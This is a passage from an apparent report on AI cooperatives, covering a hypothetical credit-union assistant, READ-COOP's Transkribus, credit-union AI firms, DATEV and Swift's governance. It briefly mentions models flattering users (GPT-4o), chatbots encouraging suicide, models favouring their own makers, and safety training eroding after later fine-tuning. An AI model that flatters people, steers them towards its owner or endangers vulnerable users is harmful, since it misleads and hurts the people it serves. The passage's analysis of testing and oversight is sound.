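Members can fine-tune a base model to make answers they dislike less likely, but this often leaves the underlying knowledge in place, and an unusual question can bring it out. Shi and colleagues likewise say that developers have limited ability to remove the effect of particular data once training is over. Leaving the relevant data out of the original training works much better. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes 2025 research on open-weight models in which this removed a capability so thoroughly that the removal withstood deliberate attempts to reverse it. The paper's own methods came close to the same result without a separate training run for each version of the model. But only the developer of a base model can use either approach.

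Later training can also undo earlier training. *Train Separately, Merge Together* reports that a model's safety behaviour deteriorates when safety training is followed by training in mathematics and coding. The hardship rule could weaken in the same way if the credit unions next trained the assistant to process loan applications faster. Beltoft and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* that found narrow training can also make a model misbehave in unrelated areas. The credit unions should therefore repeat all their tests after every round of training, including tests unrelated to loans.

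Ordinary software can back up a rule as simple as this one. The interface could hold back any answer that names a loan until relief has come up in the conversation. It would have to do this for every borrower, as the smallest credit union wanted, or use a second model to identify borrowers in difficulty. This kind of filter can't enforce a rule about fairness or tone.

### Testing and release

Each credit union should write some of the tests, because each knows its own borrowers. In one test, a man asks about several other things before adding that he is two payments behind on his truck and wants to borrow $3,000. The assistant passes if it explains the relief his credit union offers before it describes a loan. It fails if it describes the loan first or invents a form of relief. In other tests, the borrower isn't in financial trouble, and the assistant fails if it brings up hardship.

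Members should set the pass mark before they see any results. Bachmann and colleagues propose binding thresholds that a finished system must meet, and suggest taking the median of what members ask for. If the credit unions propose 90%, 95% and 100%, the median and the average are both 95%. If the one that wants 90% asks for 0% to drag the result down, the average falls to 65% but the median stays at 95%.

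An overall pass mark can hide poor results for one member. Suppose the assistant passes 97% of the tests from the largest credit union, 92% from the middle one and 72% from the smallest, whose borrowers often write in Spanish. If each member's share of the tests matches its share of the records, the overall score is 95%, and the assistant is ready for release even though more than a quarter of the smallest credit union's struggling borrowers would hear about a loan first. A better rule would require 95% on each member's own tests and allow at most 5% of unnecessary mentions. With 300 tests from each member, a measured 95% could easily be two or three points too high or too low, so a narrow pass would justify a second round of tests.

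The choice of grader can matter as much as the pass mark. If an AI model marks the answers, staff should check a sample by hand, since changing the grader changed the results of the sponsored-flight tests. The board then votes on release. Its members will be under pressure to approve a product they have already paid for, and they may overrule testers' doubts, as OpenAI did when it released the flattering GPT-4o. Having the testers report directly to the board, not to the engineers, would help.

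### Monitoring, complaints and leaving

After release, people will ask the assistant questions that nobody thought to test. Staff could read a random sample of loan conversations every month and count how often relief came first. Ostrom's principles, which Garrido-Merchán applies to AI, require monitors to answer to the users of a shared resource, or to be users themselves. A committee of the members' staff would meet that standard better than the engineering team.

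The credit unions also have to monitor one another. Each probably controls part of its own system prompt, so the largest could tell the assistant to keep talk of relief short, and the rule would still exist but not be followed in practice. Ostrom's answer is penalties that start small and grow, so the cooperative might first warn the member, then take away its right to edit its prompt, and expel it only as a last resort.

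Affected non-members can formally influence the model only through complaints. A borrower who took out a loan without hearing about relief needs a quick, free way to complain to a panel that can reopen her case. Her complaint should also become a new test, because the next version of the model may otherwise repeat the mistake.

A credit union that wants to leave the cooperative should know in advance what it can take. The contract could let it keep a copy of the current model and its own training pairs. Under federated averaging, the remaining members would still benefit from the training done on its records.

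### A cooperative that skips the training

Nathan Schneider, in *An inference cooperative for academic AI*, proposes a simpler arrangement for universities that would skip most of these steps. The cooperative would run various existing open-weight models on shared servers, rented at first, and let users choose which model to use. It would not train a base model. Member universities would elect the board, which would hire the managers. Schneider expects running costs to match vendors' prices, though he bases this on AI-generated financial models that he says he can't fully vouch for.

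Schneider divides decisions between the centre and each campus. The cooperative would run the large servers and handle upgrades, accessibility and liability. Each campus would set its own policies and system prompts, so one could tell the models to teach step by step and another could allow direct answers. This avoids many of the disputes that a single fine-tuned model causes, but prompts are weaker than training. In a later addition to the proposal, he calls for the board to include student representatives, chosen by students, from the beginning. A credit-union cooperative could reserve seats for depositors in the same way.

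The cooperative would face a hard choice between privacy and monitoring. It could run the models so that not even its administrators can read conversations, or it could let universities inspect the conversations for cheating and misuse. The credit unions face the same conflict, because nobody can count how often the assistant mentioned relief without reading what borrowers wrote.

In the same addition, Schneider raises the worry that members of a cooperative would take on liability for what its models say. He mentions factual errors, flattery and cases in which chatbots have encouraged suicide, and he accepts that no safeguard is certain to work. He thinks the danger is serious enough that it might justify leaving the job to an outside company, although he calls that "merely a delegation of accountability". He also thinks several institutions together may cope with the problem better than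 one.

The same could happen on a smaller scale to the credit unions. Because they trained the assistant, tested it and voted to release it, they could owe a borrower money if it wrongly tells her that she may skip a payment and she loses her car. How much they would owe depends on her local law and their contracts, so they should get legal advice and insurance before the release vote. One of Schneider's remedies is to allow only approved uses, though he admits that this would rule out the casual questions many people now ask chatbots. That would be a real loss to a university, but a credit union has little need for an assistant that answers questions about anything except money.

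## What have member-owned AI providers delivered so far?

The three credit unions with the hardship rule are a hypothetical example. Few real cooperatives build and run their own AI. *The artificial intelligence cooperative* (Terras, Anzinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that a year of searching turned up only one that openly develops and hosts an AI platform for others to use. That cooperative is READ-COOP in Innsbruck, Austria, whose Transkribus service turns images of old handwriting into text.

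Seven of the study's nine authors declared that they were on READ-COOP's board, so the study is largely the firm's account of itself. Its figures on members, meetings and staff are still useful, and the journal published two reviewers' criticisms alongside the authors' replies. Less evidence is available on the AI companies that US credit unions have founded and on the AI tools of DATEV, a large cooperative of German tax advisers.

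### A service that public money built

An archive may have millions of photographed pages of court records that nobody can search because they haven't been typed out. A Transkribus user uploads the images, the software finds the lines of writing, and a model transcribes them. The user can correct the transcription and use the corrections to train a model for a particular clerk's handwriting. With users' consent, READ-COOP also uses their transcriptions to improve the models it offers to everyone.

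Universities developed Transkribus between 2013 and 2019 with €10.6 million from the European Commission. By early 2019 it had 20,000 registered users, but the grant was due to end that June. Günter Mühlberger, who led the work at the University of Innsbruck, had been thinking about a cooperative since 2012 or 2013, when he wanted universities to buy text-recognition software jointly in bulk. A cooperative bank's advisory service helped him plan one. Business incubators were less helpful because they were used to limited companies in which the university holds shares.

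Twelve founding members joined READ-COOP on 1 July 2019, including two universities and a computer-vision company, Naver Labs Europe. They chose to form a European Cooperative Society, which requires at least €30,000 in capital. READ-COOP raised its starting money from the first members' shares and from contracts that Mühlberger had already won, such as transcribing records for the national archives of the Netherlands and Finland. The university provided office space and computing for the first few months. READ-COOP therefore never had to get members to pay for a model that didn't exist yet, which is the hardest part of starting an AI cooperative.

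Transkribus had about 26,000 registered users when READ-COOP took it over and 235,000 in October 2024. By then it had processed more than 90 million images. The user count is cumulative, so it includes people who tried the service once and never came back. The roughly one million pages that users upload each month are better evidence that people rely on it.

Membership fees pay for very little of this. In October 2024, READ-COOP had 227 members and 36 staff, equivalent to 20.75 full-time posts. At the rates it charges, those members would have contributed about €38,000 a year. Like a vendor, it earns most of its money by selling credits and subscriptions for processing pages and by taking on large contracts. In early 2024, after a period of fast hiring, it cut its workforce slightly and reduced staff costs from 85% to 70% of turnover.

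READ-COOP has operated for more than seven years since its grant ended, and in 2025 it replaced its founding chair and its first managing director. Terras and colleagues cite figures suggesting that 80% of cooperatives survive their first five years, compared with 44% of companies in general. If those figures are right, READ-COOP's survival is encouraging but not unusual for a cooperative.

### What a vote costs

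An individual can join READ-COOP by buying one share for €250, which carries one vote, and then pays €62.50 a year. An institution needs four shares for each vote, can have at most five votes, which cost €5,000, and pays €250 a year. Members may buy more shares to support the cooperative, but these carry no extra votes.

These rules give individuals more influence than their money would buy in an ordinary company. In October 2024, individuals made up 45% of members and owned 10% of the shares. If each held one share, individuals had at least 30% of the votes, and READ-COOP's total share capital was about €255,000, a small sum compared with the grants. Universities, libraries and archives together owned 56% of the shares, and companies owned 10%.

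READ-COOP's members take part much more than members of the rural electric cooperatives, where turnout is often below 10%. The table shows attendance at READ-COOP's annual general meetings, including members who sent a proxy.

| Year | Members | Present or by proxy | Share of members | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 55 | 34 | 62% | 82% |
| 2021 | 87 | 49 | 56% | 69% |
| 2022 | 113 | 41 | 36% | 54% |
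| 2023 | 147 | 58 | 39% | 51% |
| 2024 | 209 | 61 | 29% | 36% |
| 2025 | 255 | 75 | 29% | 41% |

Terras and colleagues report average attendance of 42%, but that average counts every year equally, including 2020, when there were only 55 members. Pooling the six years gives 37%, and attendance at the two most recent meetings was 29%. Newer members seem less involved than the founders, as Hansmann's theory would predict for a growing cooperative. The share of votes represented at meetings is always higher than the share of members present, so institutions with several votes probably attend more often than other members.

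Members vote on changes to the statutes and oversee the finances. They can also question staff in a private Slack channel and attend monthly online meetings, which drew 50 to 75 members in 2024. Most of the study's examples of member influence are consultations rather than votes. READ-COOP asked members about a new pricing system and about replacing its desktop program with a web version, and it tests designs for new features with them before writing the code. A vendor could consult its customers in the same ways, but it would have less reason to worry about ignoring their answers.

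Employees hold at least two seats on READ-COOP's board, which has at most five. At the Drivers Cooperative in New York, the engineers quarreled with the members and kept the code. Having staff on the board lets both sides argue out their disagreements before anyone resigns, though a similar split could still happen.

Most Transkribus users have no vote. There were roughly a thousand accounts for every member in 2024, although one university's membership may cover hundreds of researchers. Non-members can contact the help desk and attend the user conference, but not the members' meetings. Members pay less than other users for credits, so they have some interest in keeping prices high for everyone else, as the brokers who owned stock exchanges did. A user who objects can become a member for €250, which an archive can afford more easily than a student.

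### What members said in 2023

In autumn 2023, Terras and colleagues invited all READ-COOP members to fill in a survey and received 34 replies. The respondents included 29% of individual members and representatives of 21% of member institutions, and six people answered in both roles. More than half had joined in READ-COOP's first 18 months. Terras and colleagues did not take part in the survey themselves.

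The replies were mostly positive. Asked how membership made them feel, 32 of the 34 respondents chose "engaged" and 23 chose "included", while three said they felt ignored. Twenty-seven saw a significant difference between READ-COOP and technology companies that are not cooperatives. One of the few sceptics said that general meetings sometimes felt like marketing events.

Seven members mentioned the discount as a reason for joining, seven wanted to support the service's development and seven believed in READ-COOP. Only three said they had joined to influence its direction. Economic theory treats control as one of the two main benefits of ownership, but few of these members seem to have bought their shares for it.

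Eight members complained about cost. One wrote that "Transkribus is expensive to use, and you don't own the model data". The same member asked whether READ-COOP prioritises large institutions, such as national archives, or smaller users, such as museums. Disagreement over these priorities could grow as membership widens. About a quarter did not know how READ-COOP planned to reinvest its profits.

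A survey like this can't show how typical members feel, because the most committed ones were the most likely to answer. Most respondents had been to a general meeting at some point, whereas only 39% of members attended the one in 2023. Terras and colleagues cite research that a response rate of 20–25% can give reliable estimates in a small group, but that reduces random error, not the bias from enthusiasts choosing to reply. They acknowledge that the respondents were very committed and plan a separate survey of users.

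### What the reviewers disputed

The first reviewer was R. Trebor Scholz, who has long campaigned for online platforms owned by their users or workers. He called READ-COOP a wonderful example but an aberration, because few cooperatives could expect €10.6 million in grants and the support of a university. He also thought the participation figures looked too good to be true, since 84% of respondents said they had attended a monthly meeting. In reply, the authors added attendance records for the whole membership, which show much lower participation, and described READ-COOP as a possible outlier. Scholz approved the revised version in October 2025.

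Thibault Clérice, of the French research institute Inria, rejected the first version and disclosed that he helps develop eScriptorium, a competing tool. He had not yet reported on the revised version when Scholz approved it.

Clérice's main objection was that the study credited the cooperative form with a success that had other causes. Transkribus was the first service of its kind that needed no technical skill, and it had attracted thousands of users before the cooperative existed. It also becomes more useful as more people join and share models. Research teams that use it can bring in partners who might otherwise have picked another tool. The free credits work as marketing. Terras and colleagues accepted these points and added them to the paper, but still argue that the cooperative form has helped Transkribus survive and grow. There is no investor-owned version of Transkribus to compare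 it with, so the evidence can't show whether they are right.

Clérice's second objection was that users can export their images, transcriptions and training data, but not the model they trained on that data. He pointed out that until 2024 the terms of service permitted users to export such models. READ-COOP then removed the clause, apparently without telling users, although he believes it had never offered the feature. The published reply does not mention the clause. An archive that leaves would have to train a new model elsewhere, so Transkribus creates some of the same lock-in that makes people wary of vendors.

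READ-COOP says it keeps its models and core software closed because a large AI company could copy them and destroy its business. This is a reasonable fear for a small firm that depends on selling access. But READ-COOP built its current recognition engine by adapting TrOCR, a model that other researchers had published, so it has benefited from openness that it doesn't offer others. It does sell a version that organisations can run on their own servers if they can't send their documents elsewhere.

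Clérice also compared READ-COOP with OpenAI, since both train models on users' data and then sell access to them. Terras and colleagues replied that the comparison was misleading because READ-COOP has no shareholders to enrich, and any user can become an owner and vote on how it uses the data. This difference is real but matters little to a user who doesn't join. READ-COOP does not tell users which documents most of its models were trained on, and it names contributors only when they have worked with it directly and agreed to be named.

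Terras and colleagues also say that READ-COOP could not follow OpenAI in restructuring for investors, because every co-owner would have to agree. Members can sell shares back only at face value, so they would not profit if the firm's value rose. This removes much of the temptation that led insurers to sell the company holding their pooled claims records. The guarantee may be weaker than it sounds, since members can vote to amend the statutes and a future majority might look for a way round them. Another drawback is that if READ-COOP runs short of money, it can't sell itself to an investor and would have to ask its members to buy more shares.

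### The credit unions' AI companies

The credit union companies are much younger, and it is hard to find out who owns each one, whose model it runs on and how well that model performs.

In its launch release, misdated 2025, CUltivate names three founders: the Filene Research Institute, which studies credit unions; Vizo Financial, which serves member credit unions; and Vertice AI, a technology company. CUltivate promises in the release that it will be majority-owned by "credit unions and the credit union movement", but gives no percentages there. "The credit union movement" could include Filene, so the founders might be able to keep the promise even if ordinary credit unions held much less than half the shares. CUltivate also invites "ecosystem partners" to invest, a term that could include suppliers.

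CUltivate has also promised a committee of credit union experts and leaders to oversee the choice of data for training and updates. This is one of the few concrete ways any of these companies has announced for its industry to shape a model. The committee could keep out bad sources, such as guidance that a regulator has withdrawn. But it is advisory, and CUltivate doesn't explain in the release who appoints its members or whether the company must follow their advice. The committee's job is also limited to data, so it doesn't cover rules for the model's behaviour, such as what to tell a struggling borrower.

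According to the launch release, CUltivate minimises bias and misinformation, but the release gives no test results and doesn't name a base model. CUltivate's chief operating officer told Shoukat that the product adds credit union material to general AI models. A credit union that invests would therefore own part of the material, the interface and the brand, but someone else probably controls much of the model that generates the answers.

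According to CU Times, AI Studio offers advice, a marketplace of AI products from outside vendors, and joint projects to develop custom tools. A credit union can also share a part-time chief AI officer with others. AI Studio does not seem to be building a general model, which makes it closer to a buyers' club than to a model owner. That may be what many credit unions need. In the industry survey that CU Times cites, 58% of respondents had trouble connecting new technology to their existing systems, and the most common cause of disappointing projects was poor support or performance from the vendor.

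AI Studio estimates that a credit union pursuing AI alone could spend about $1.16 million a year. This covers executives, advice, help with integration, a test environment and staff to evaluate products. It leaves out the cost of training a base model, and it comes from a company with an interest in making the lone route look expensive. Even so, it shows why small credit unions might want to share:

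| Credit union | Assets | $1.16 million as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Suncoast, the largest founder | $19.6 billion | 0.006% |
| PenAir, the smallest founder | $2.7 billion | 0.04% |
| A credit union at the $50 million mark | $50 million | 2.3% |

More than half of US credit unions have less than $50 million in assets and could not come close to paying this. AI Studio's services are open to all of them, at what its president calls "a fraction of that cost". But its ten founding credit unions have about $78 billion in combined assets, and even the smallest has more than $2.5 billion. The ten also partly own the other founder, a company called Circuit. The announcement doesn't say how they divided the shares or whether small customers can buy any. If they can't, a small credit union will be a customer of AI Studio much as it would be of a vendor. It should at least ask whether vendors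 pay for a place in the marketplace, because commissions would give AI Studio a reason to recommend the wrong product.

Scienaptic, which sells software for lending decisions, has a credit union service organization (CUSO) in which client credit unions hold stakes. Ownership matters more here than for an office assistant because the software helps decide who gets a loan. The credit unions' interests as owners and as customers largely coincide. A rejected applicant has no stake and would depend on fair-lending law for protection whoever owned the software.

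A credit union also should not assume that the federal regulator has checked a CUSO's model. Part-owners could jointly pay for one independent test and share the results. That would be a cheap benefit of ownership, and a group of credit unions could insist on it before investing.

### DATEV's rented models

DATEV, based in Nuremberg, supplies software to tax advisers, auditors and lawyers. It had 40,293 members in December 2025, when Germany had 53,124 tax advisory firms, according to the February issue of DATEV magazin (2026). The magazine lists 904,618 DATEV customers in total, so most customers are not members. Membership has stopped growing, partly because tax firms are merging. DATEV has far more money and technical skill than READ-COOP or any group of small credit unions, so it is a good test of how independent members can become.

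Even DATEV has used a vendor's model. According to a Microsoft customer story, DATEV built its AI Workshop, a platform where members could try early tools, on the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models. The six prototypes included a summariser, a chatbot called DATEV-GPT and a generator of appeals, which tax advisers might use to contest an assessment. DATEV used the rented model for quick experiments and may have chosen differently for finished products such as its Copilot.

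DATEV has kept more control over data. It runs its own data centres and, according to the May 2026 issue of DATEV magazin, permanently stores sensitive data only there, never in a public cloud. For a tax adviser with a legal duty of confidentiality, this may matter more than who trained the model. But the promise covers only storage. It doesn't rule out sending text to an outside model for the few seconds needed to produce an answer, and members would have to ask about that separately. DATEV also uses encryption and anonymisation, according to the magazine.

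Martin Seebe, who advises DATEV on its computing platforms, told the magazine that the company can't yet fully "pull the plug" on outside suppliers overnight, though that remains the ideal. DATEV tries to make suppliers replaceable by using open standards, avoiding features that only one vendor offers and packaging its software so it can run elsewhere. Some of its payment services run in outside clouds, and moving them at short notice would be laborious but possible.

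DATEV has compared several arrangements, including a European cloud and a system built entirely on open-source software. According to the magazine, none of them would end its dependence on foreign chips, servers, software components and security updates. Alternatives to the big American suppliers are also often more expensive or less capable. If an organisation with 40,000 members can't be fully independent, a cooperative of thirty hospitals can't be either. But it can copy DATEV's more modest aim of being able to leave any one supplier at a bearable cost. This may be easier with AI than with payments, because an assistant that uses one rented model can often be switched to another, provided somebody repeats the tests.

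### Are the models any better?

READ-COOP has survived, people use its service heavily, and its most active members like it, but this doesn't show that its models are better than a vendor's. Even the committed members who answered the survey doubted that. Asked what a cooperative structure improves in a technology provider, 62% chose transparency and 59% trustworthiness, but only 26% chose efficiency and 21% effectiveness.

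Transkribus measures accuracy by character error rate, the share of characters that a model gets wrong. By early 2019, before READ-COOP existed, the average for handwriting was already about 5%, or about 75 mistakes on a page of 1,500 characters. Terras and colleagues again put it at 5% in their account of the following five years. The average may hide progress, because users have since trained models on many more scripts, some of which are probably harder to read. But it gives no evidence that cooperative ownership made the models more accurate.

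The published rates may also overstate performance. Clérice noted that they come from pages developers use to check a model while building it. The model can end up suited to those pages and do worse on new ones. A stricter test would use pages that played no part in its development.

The strongest evidence that cooperation helps is Dutch Demeter I, a model for Dutch documents that READ-COOP released in February 2024. Members including Amsterdam's city archive and the Dutch national archive let READ-COOP use their transcriptions. The training data totaled 18 million words, and the model's error rate was 4.9%. Archives might be less willing to give transcriptions to a company that could profit from them, so common ownership may have helped READ-COOP collect better training data than a vendor easily could. But the archives might also have shared their transcriptions with a university or a charity.

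General vendor models are now Transkribus's main competition. In 2025 Terras and colleagues wrote that large language models could not yet match the quality or quantity of Transkribus's transcriptions of historical handwriting. They have an interest in that conclusion, and such models have improved quickly since. In February 2026 Florian Stauder, one of READ-COOP's two directors, told Park (2026), in *Bringing AI back to the community*, that models like ChatGPT were "getting better and better" at recognising text. He said that even experienced Transkribus users often combine it with other tools. At its 2026 conference Transkribus (2026) promised an "honest stocktake" of its position as general models enter its field.

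READ-COOP has decided to connect outside language models to its platform instead of building large ones. Stauder and his co-director, Michaela Prien, told Park that users will have to opt in, and that the platform will show them what data it shares with the outside model and for how long. READ-COOP's own models will remain the foundation. The decision looks sensible because members keep their documents in one place and can still use the best model for a task. But they will also be paying in part for a vendor's model over which they have no vote.

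Stauder argues that archives need more than good predictions. A language model biased toward modern spelling may silently correct a clerk's odd spelling of a surname, so a family historian searching for the original form would find nothing. An archive may also want to run the same model again in five years with the same result, which a vendor that retires old versions can't promise. These are good reasons to prefer a specialised model under members' control, but they need testing. Members could each contribute a few hundred pages that no model was trained on, run them through Transkribus and several vendor models, and count the errors and silent corrections. The test would cost little, and they could repeat it every year.

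Even a clear win for Transkribus would be weak evidence of how a cooperative's chatbot would behave. A transcription is right if it matches the page, so the archive, the historian and the model's owner all want the same answer, and nobody profits from a misread name. The conflicts of interest that make vendors worrying, such as gaining from flattering users or steering them towards a sponsor, arise when a model gives advice.

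CUltivate and DATEV are closer to those conflicts, and outsiders could test their assistants with methods researchers have already used on vendors. They could ask CUltivate's assistant and ChatGPT to help a loan officer reply to the same hundred struggling borrowers, then count how often each puts hardship relief before a new loan. They could also ask DATEV's assistant to compare DATEV's software with a rival's. It might well recommend DATEV's, since Lehr and colleagues found that models favour whichever company they are told made them.

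## Whom do Swift and shared credit bureaus serve?

Existing AI cooperatives are too small or too new to show much about what happens when a whole industry relies on a service its members own. Banks have relied on two such services for decades. Swift is a cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. Credit bureaus collect lenders' records of who has repaid their debts, and in some countries the lenders own the bureau. Both affect millions of people who have no vote in how they are run, as a shared AI model would.

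### Votes that follow use

When a bakery in Lyon pays a flour mill in Canada, the bakery's bank sends a Swift message that gives the amount, currency, date and parties. The banks act on the message, and Swift never holds the money. Swift has existed since 1973, and in 2023 carried an average of 47.6 million messages a day for about 11,800 institutions, according to the National Bank of Belgium's *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services* (2024).

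Swift's members have votes in proportion to how much they use the network, rather than one vote each. Swift's by-laws (2024) set each member's number of shares according to the fees it pays for network services, and each share carries one vote. The board recalculates the shares at least every three years, so a bank whose traffic has grown faster than other banks' must buy more shares and gains votes. The routine recalculation in 2015 moved about 10% of the shares and changed which countries had seats on the board, according to Swift's *Share Re-Allocation and Board Changes* (2015).

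The by-laws also deal with two problems that have troubled other cooperatives. A large user can't leave the investing to others, because an eligible organisation must become a shareholder once its fees would entitle it to five shares. Members also can't sell their shares to an outside investor. A bank that leaves receives only the value of its shares in Swift's accounts, so it has less reason to push for a sale than the insurers had when their data-pooling association became a company. A 75% majority could still wind Swift up and share out whatever was left.

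Countries matter as well as banks. Swift has been replacing its board in 2026, but for years it had up to 25 directors, and the seats depended on how many shares each country's members held together:

| Countries, ranked by shares | Directors they could propose | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 6th | Two each | 12 |
| 7th to 16th | One each | 10 |
| All others | One for each group of countries, up to three groups | 3 |

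Sixteen countries could propose 22 of Swift's 25 directors. Swift describes this arrangement as a way to reflect use of the network and uphold its neutrality. The by-laws protect smaller countries a little. If one country's members hold 30% of the shares present at a general meeting, their votes count as only 20%.

Voting by use seems fair when members are deciding who should pay for what, but it is less suited to deciding how a model should treat people. If the three credit unions in the earlier example had voted by use, the largest would probably have defeated the hardship rule on its own.

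Most of Swift's users have no vote because they aren't shareholders. In 2024, only 2,335 of its 11,800 users, about one in five, held shares. Directors had to work for a shareholder or a related organisation, so nobody on the board represented small businesses such as bakeries.

### Oversight by persuasion

If Swift stopped working, payments and securities trades would stall in many countries at once. A bank that owns a few shares has neither the means nor much reason to guard against that on everyone's behalf, so central banks took on the job. Nikolaï Boeckx, who heads Swift oversight at the National Bank of Belgium, writes in Financial Forum that the G10 central banks formalised the arrangement in 1997. The Belgian bank leads the oversight because Swift is based in Belgium. Its staff follow Swift's work every day, a technical group examines particular risks, and a senior group decides what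 to recommend to Swift's board. A wider forum includes central banks from other large economies.

The overseers judge Swift against five expectations, which cover identifying risks, information security, reliability, technology planning and communication with users. In 2023, for example, they spent a week examining how Swift manages the risks from its suppliers. The overseers can raise other subjects, but the expectations are mainly about keeping the network safe and running, and aren't designed to protect the privacy of someone whose payment passes through it.

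For nearly three decades the central banks had no legal power to make Swift comply. *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten* (Van den Heuvel, 2024), the bill to change this, describes oversight that rested mainly on non-binding standards and moral persuasion. Koen Van den Heuvel, its sponsor in the Belgian parliament, later told colleagues that providers like Swift were the only critical financial infrastructure in Belgium without a binding legal framework.

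Some members of the finance committee doubted that the bill was necessary. Vermeersch and Piedboeuf's committee report (2025) records that they repeatedly asked Swift's general counsel whether the company wanted it. He replied that the existing oversight worked, that no recent event had prompted the bill, and that it wasn't for Swift to judge the proposal. One member concluded that nobody seemed to know what the bill was for.

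Belgium's parliament passed the law in April 2025. In his part of *The 2025 financial and market infrastructures and payment services report*, Vincent Versluys, a risk analyst at the National Bank of Belgium, gives three reasons for the change: Swift had begun to use more off-the-shelf technology, it was selling more services in competition with other firms, and the political and regulatory climate had changed. The law gives the National Bank enforceable powers and greater access to information. It also requires a two-tier board, checks on whether directors are fit for the job, and a whistleblowing system.

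Swift is therefore moving to a smaller supervisory board that will include independent directors. According to Swift's *Supervisory Board Nominations*, they will chair the committees on nominations, finance, risk and technology. Shareholders approved the new members in June 2026, subject to regulators' approval in October. The independent directors may not be independent of the banks, though. Van den Heuvel told the committee that the law takes account of Swift's cooperative structure, and the rules he described seem to let an independent director come from a shareholder's staff under certain conditions.

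Persuasion may have worked well, and the law may only have formalized the arrangement. Still, governments have never thought supervision by Swift's owners sufficient, even though those owners are banks with expert staff and a strong interest in the network. A cooperative that ran one model for most of a country's hospitals would give health regulators similar reasons to step in.

### A rival asks to join

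Three episodes show how Swift has treated people and organisations that don't own it. In the 1990s the French post office, La Poste, competed with banks in financial services and wanted to use Swift's network. Swift refused, under admission rules that its member banks controlled. La Poste complained to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law.

The Commission objected that Swift had a monopoly on international networks for payment messages and that its admission rules were unjustified and discriminatory. In October 1997 Swift promised to admit any institution that met the criteria for joining the payment systems of EU countries. The Commission then suspended its case, so no court decided whether Swift had broken the law.

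Pirrong found that the brokers who owned stock exchanges behaved in much the same way. Giving each member one vote would not have helped La Poste, because it had no vote until the members let it in. Swift's 2024 by-laws still require a 75% majority to approve each category of user. A new kind of lender or payment company that Swift turned away would probably have to go to a regulator, as La Poste did.

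An AI cooperative's founding rules could require it to admit any organisation that meets published technical and legal standards. This would help outsiders more if someone other than the members heard appeals against rejection.

### A government asks for the data

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury wanted to trace terrorists' money. Swift kept copies of its messages at a centre in the United States, and the Treasury used subpoenas to obtain large numbers of them. Most of the people named in those messages had no connection with terrorism and did not know that the Treasury had obtained them. *The New York Times* and other newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006.

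Swift negotiated conditions for handing over the records. American officials could search the data only for terrorism investigations, and Swift's own staff and an outside auditor watched the searches. The central banks that oversaw Swift also knew about the programme. The European Central Bank said it had learned of it in 2002, but it regarded the matter as outside its role as an overseer.

Belgium's privacy commission found in 2006 that Swift had broken data protection law, but the commission's longer investigation ended largely in Swift's favour in 2008. Swift opened a centre in Switzerland so that it could stop storing intra-European messages in the United States. In February 2010 the European Parliament rejected a temporary agreement that would have let the searches continue. That July it accepted a revised agreement, which required Europol, the EU police agency, to check each American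 request.

Swift's owners and overseers both knew about the searches, but none of them had the job of representing the people whose payments were in the records. Those people gained some protection only after journalists reported the searches and an elected parliament had the power to refuse them.

A vendor might not have done any better, because a subpoena binds an investor-owned company just as it binds a cooperative. But pooling let a government demand the records of thousands of banks from one place. An AI cooperative that stored every member's conversations on one server would create a similar target. The cooperative could lower the risk by deleting conversations early or leaving them with the hospital or credit union that collected them, but either step would make the model harder to monitor.

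### A theft from one member

In February 2016 thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and used its Swift connection to send the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 false payment orders worth nearly $1 billion. The New York Fed stopped most of them, but $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines, and much of it disappeared through casinos. US prosecutors later blamed hackers working for North Korea.

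The thieves exploited weak security at one user without breaking into Swift's central network, and the New York bank received messages that looked genuine. Each institution had been responsible for its own computers, although a careless one could also put its partners at risk.

Swift responded with a Customer Security Programme, which requires every user to follow certain security rules and report each year whether it complies. Swift later made independent assessments compulsory. It revises the rules annually with the central banks and national member groups, and the revision for 2024 turned one recommendation into a requirement.

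The programme's results look good. Between the beginning of 2021 and the National Bank of Belgium's 2024 report, no user reported a fraudulent message being sent over the network. That record depends on users reporting their incidents, and banks have also improved their security for other reasons. The central banks wanted national bank supervisors to use the security reports when deciding which banks to inspect, but supervisors had used them less than expected.

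Hansmann doubts that equal owners will discipline one another, but Swift's owners agreed to strict rules. After the theft, every bank knew that another bank's carelessness could cost it money. The members also gave up nothing they wanted to keep by fixing the problem, whereas admitting La Poste meant accepting a competitor. A shared AI model would probably benefit from similar cooperation on security. If someone stole a clinic's password and used it to put false examples into the training data, every hospital would get a worse model.

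### A trial on artificial payments

Swift has also tested a shared AI model for detecting fraud. Fraud often runs through several banks, each of which sees only part of it. A stolen payment might arrive at one bank, move to a second and leave the country through a third. Banks can't easily pool their customers' records to see the whole chain, so Swift tried federated learning, which trains a model at each bank without moving the records.

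Ten institutions had signed up when Swift (2024) announced the experiment, and 13 banks, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo, had worked with Swift by the time it reported results (Swift, 2025). The model, trained on ten million artificial transactions between the participants, was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. In a separate experiment, the banks used privacy technology to check suspicious accounts with one another in real time.

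The result fits the theory that banks can learn more together than apart. But Swift's announcement doesn't give the detection rates, so "twice as effective" could mean a rise from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 90%. It also omits the number of legitimate payments the model flagged. In GTR's *Swift signs up major banks to AI fraud prevention pilots*, a Swift spokesperson had said that reducing these false alarms was one of the aims.

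False alarms matter because fraud is rare. Suppose 100 of every million payments are fraudulent. The table uses invented figures to compare three models:

| Model | Frauds caught | Honest payments stopped | Honest payments stopped per fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at one bank | 30 | 1,000 | 33 |
| Shared, with the same rate of false alarms | 60 | 1,000 | 17 |
| Shared, with five times the rate | 60 | 5,000 | 83 |

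Both shared models are twice as good at finding fraud, so a bank that has to refund its customers' losses might be satisfied with either. The bakery would care a great deal about the difference, because under the last model its payment is five times as likely to get stuck, and its flour might not arrive.

A test on artificial data also doesn't show how well a model would detect real fraud, or whether banks would agree to use real records. People design the artificial frauds, so a model can do well by learning the patterns they put in. Real criminals change their methods once banks start to catch them. Real records are also less tidy, because banks describe the same event differently and discover some frauds months later or never. A bank that is happy to share artificial payments may object when its own customers' records are involved. The test was also small, with ten million transactions,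 about the number of messages Swift carried in five hours in 2023.

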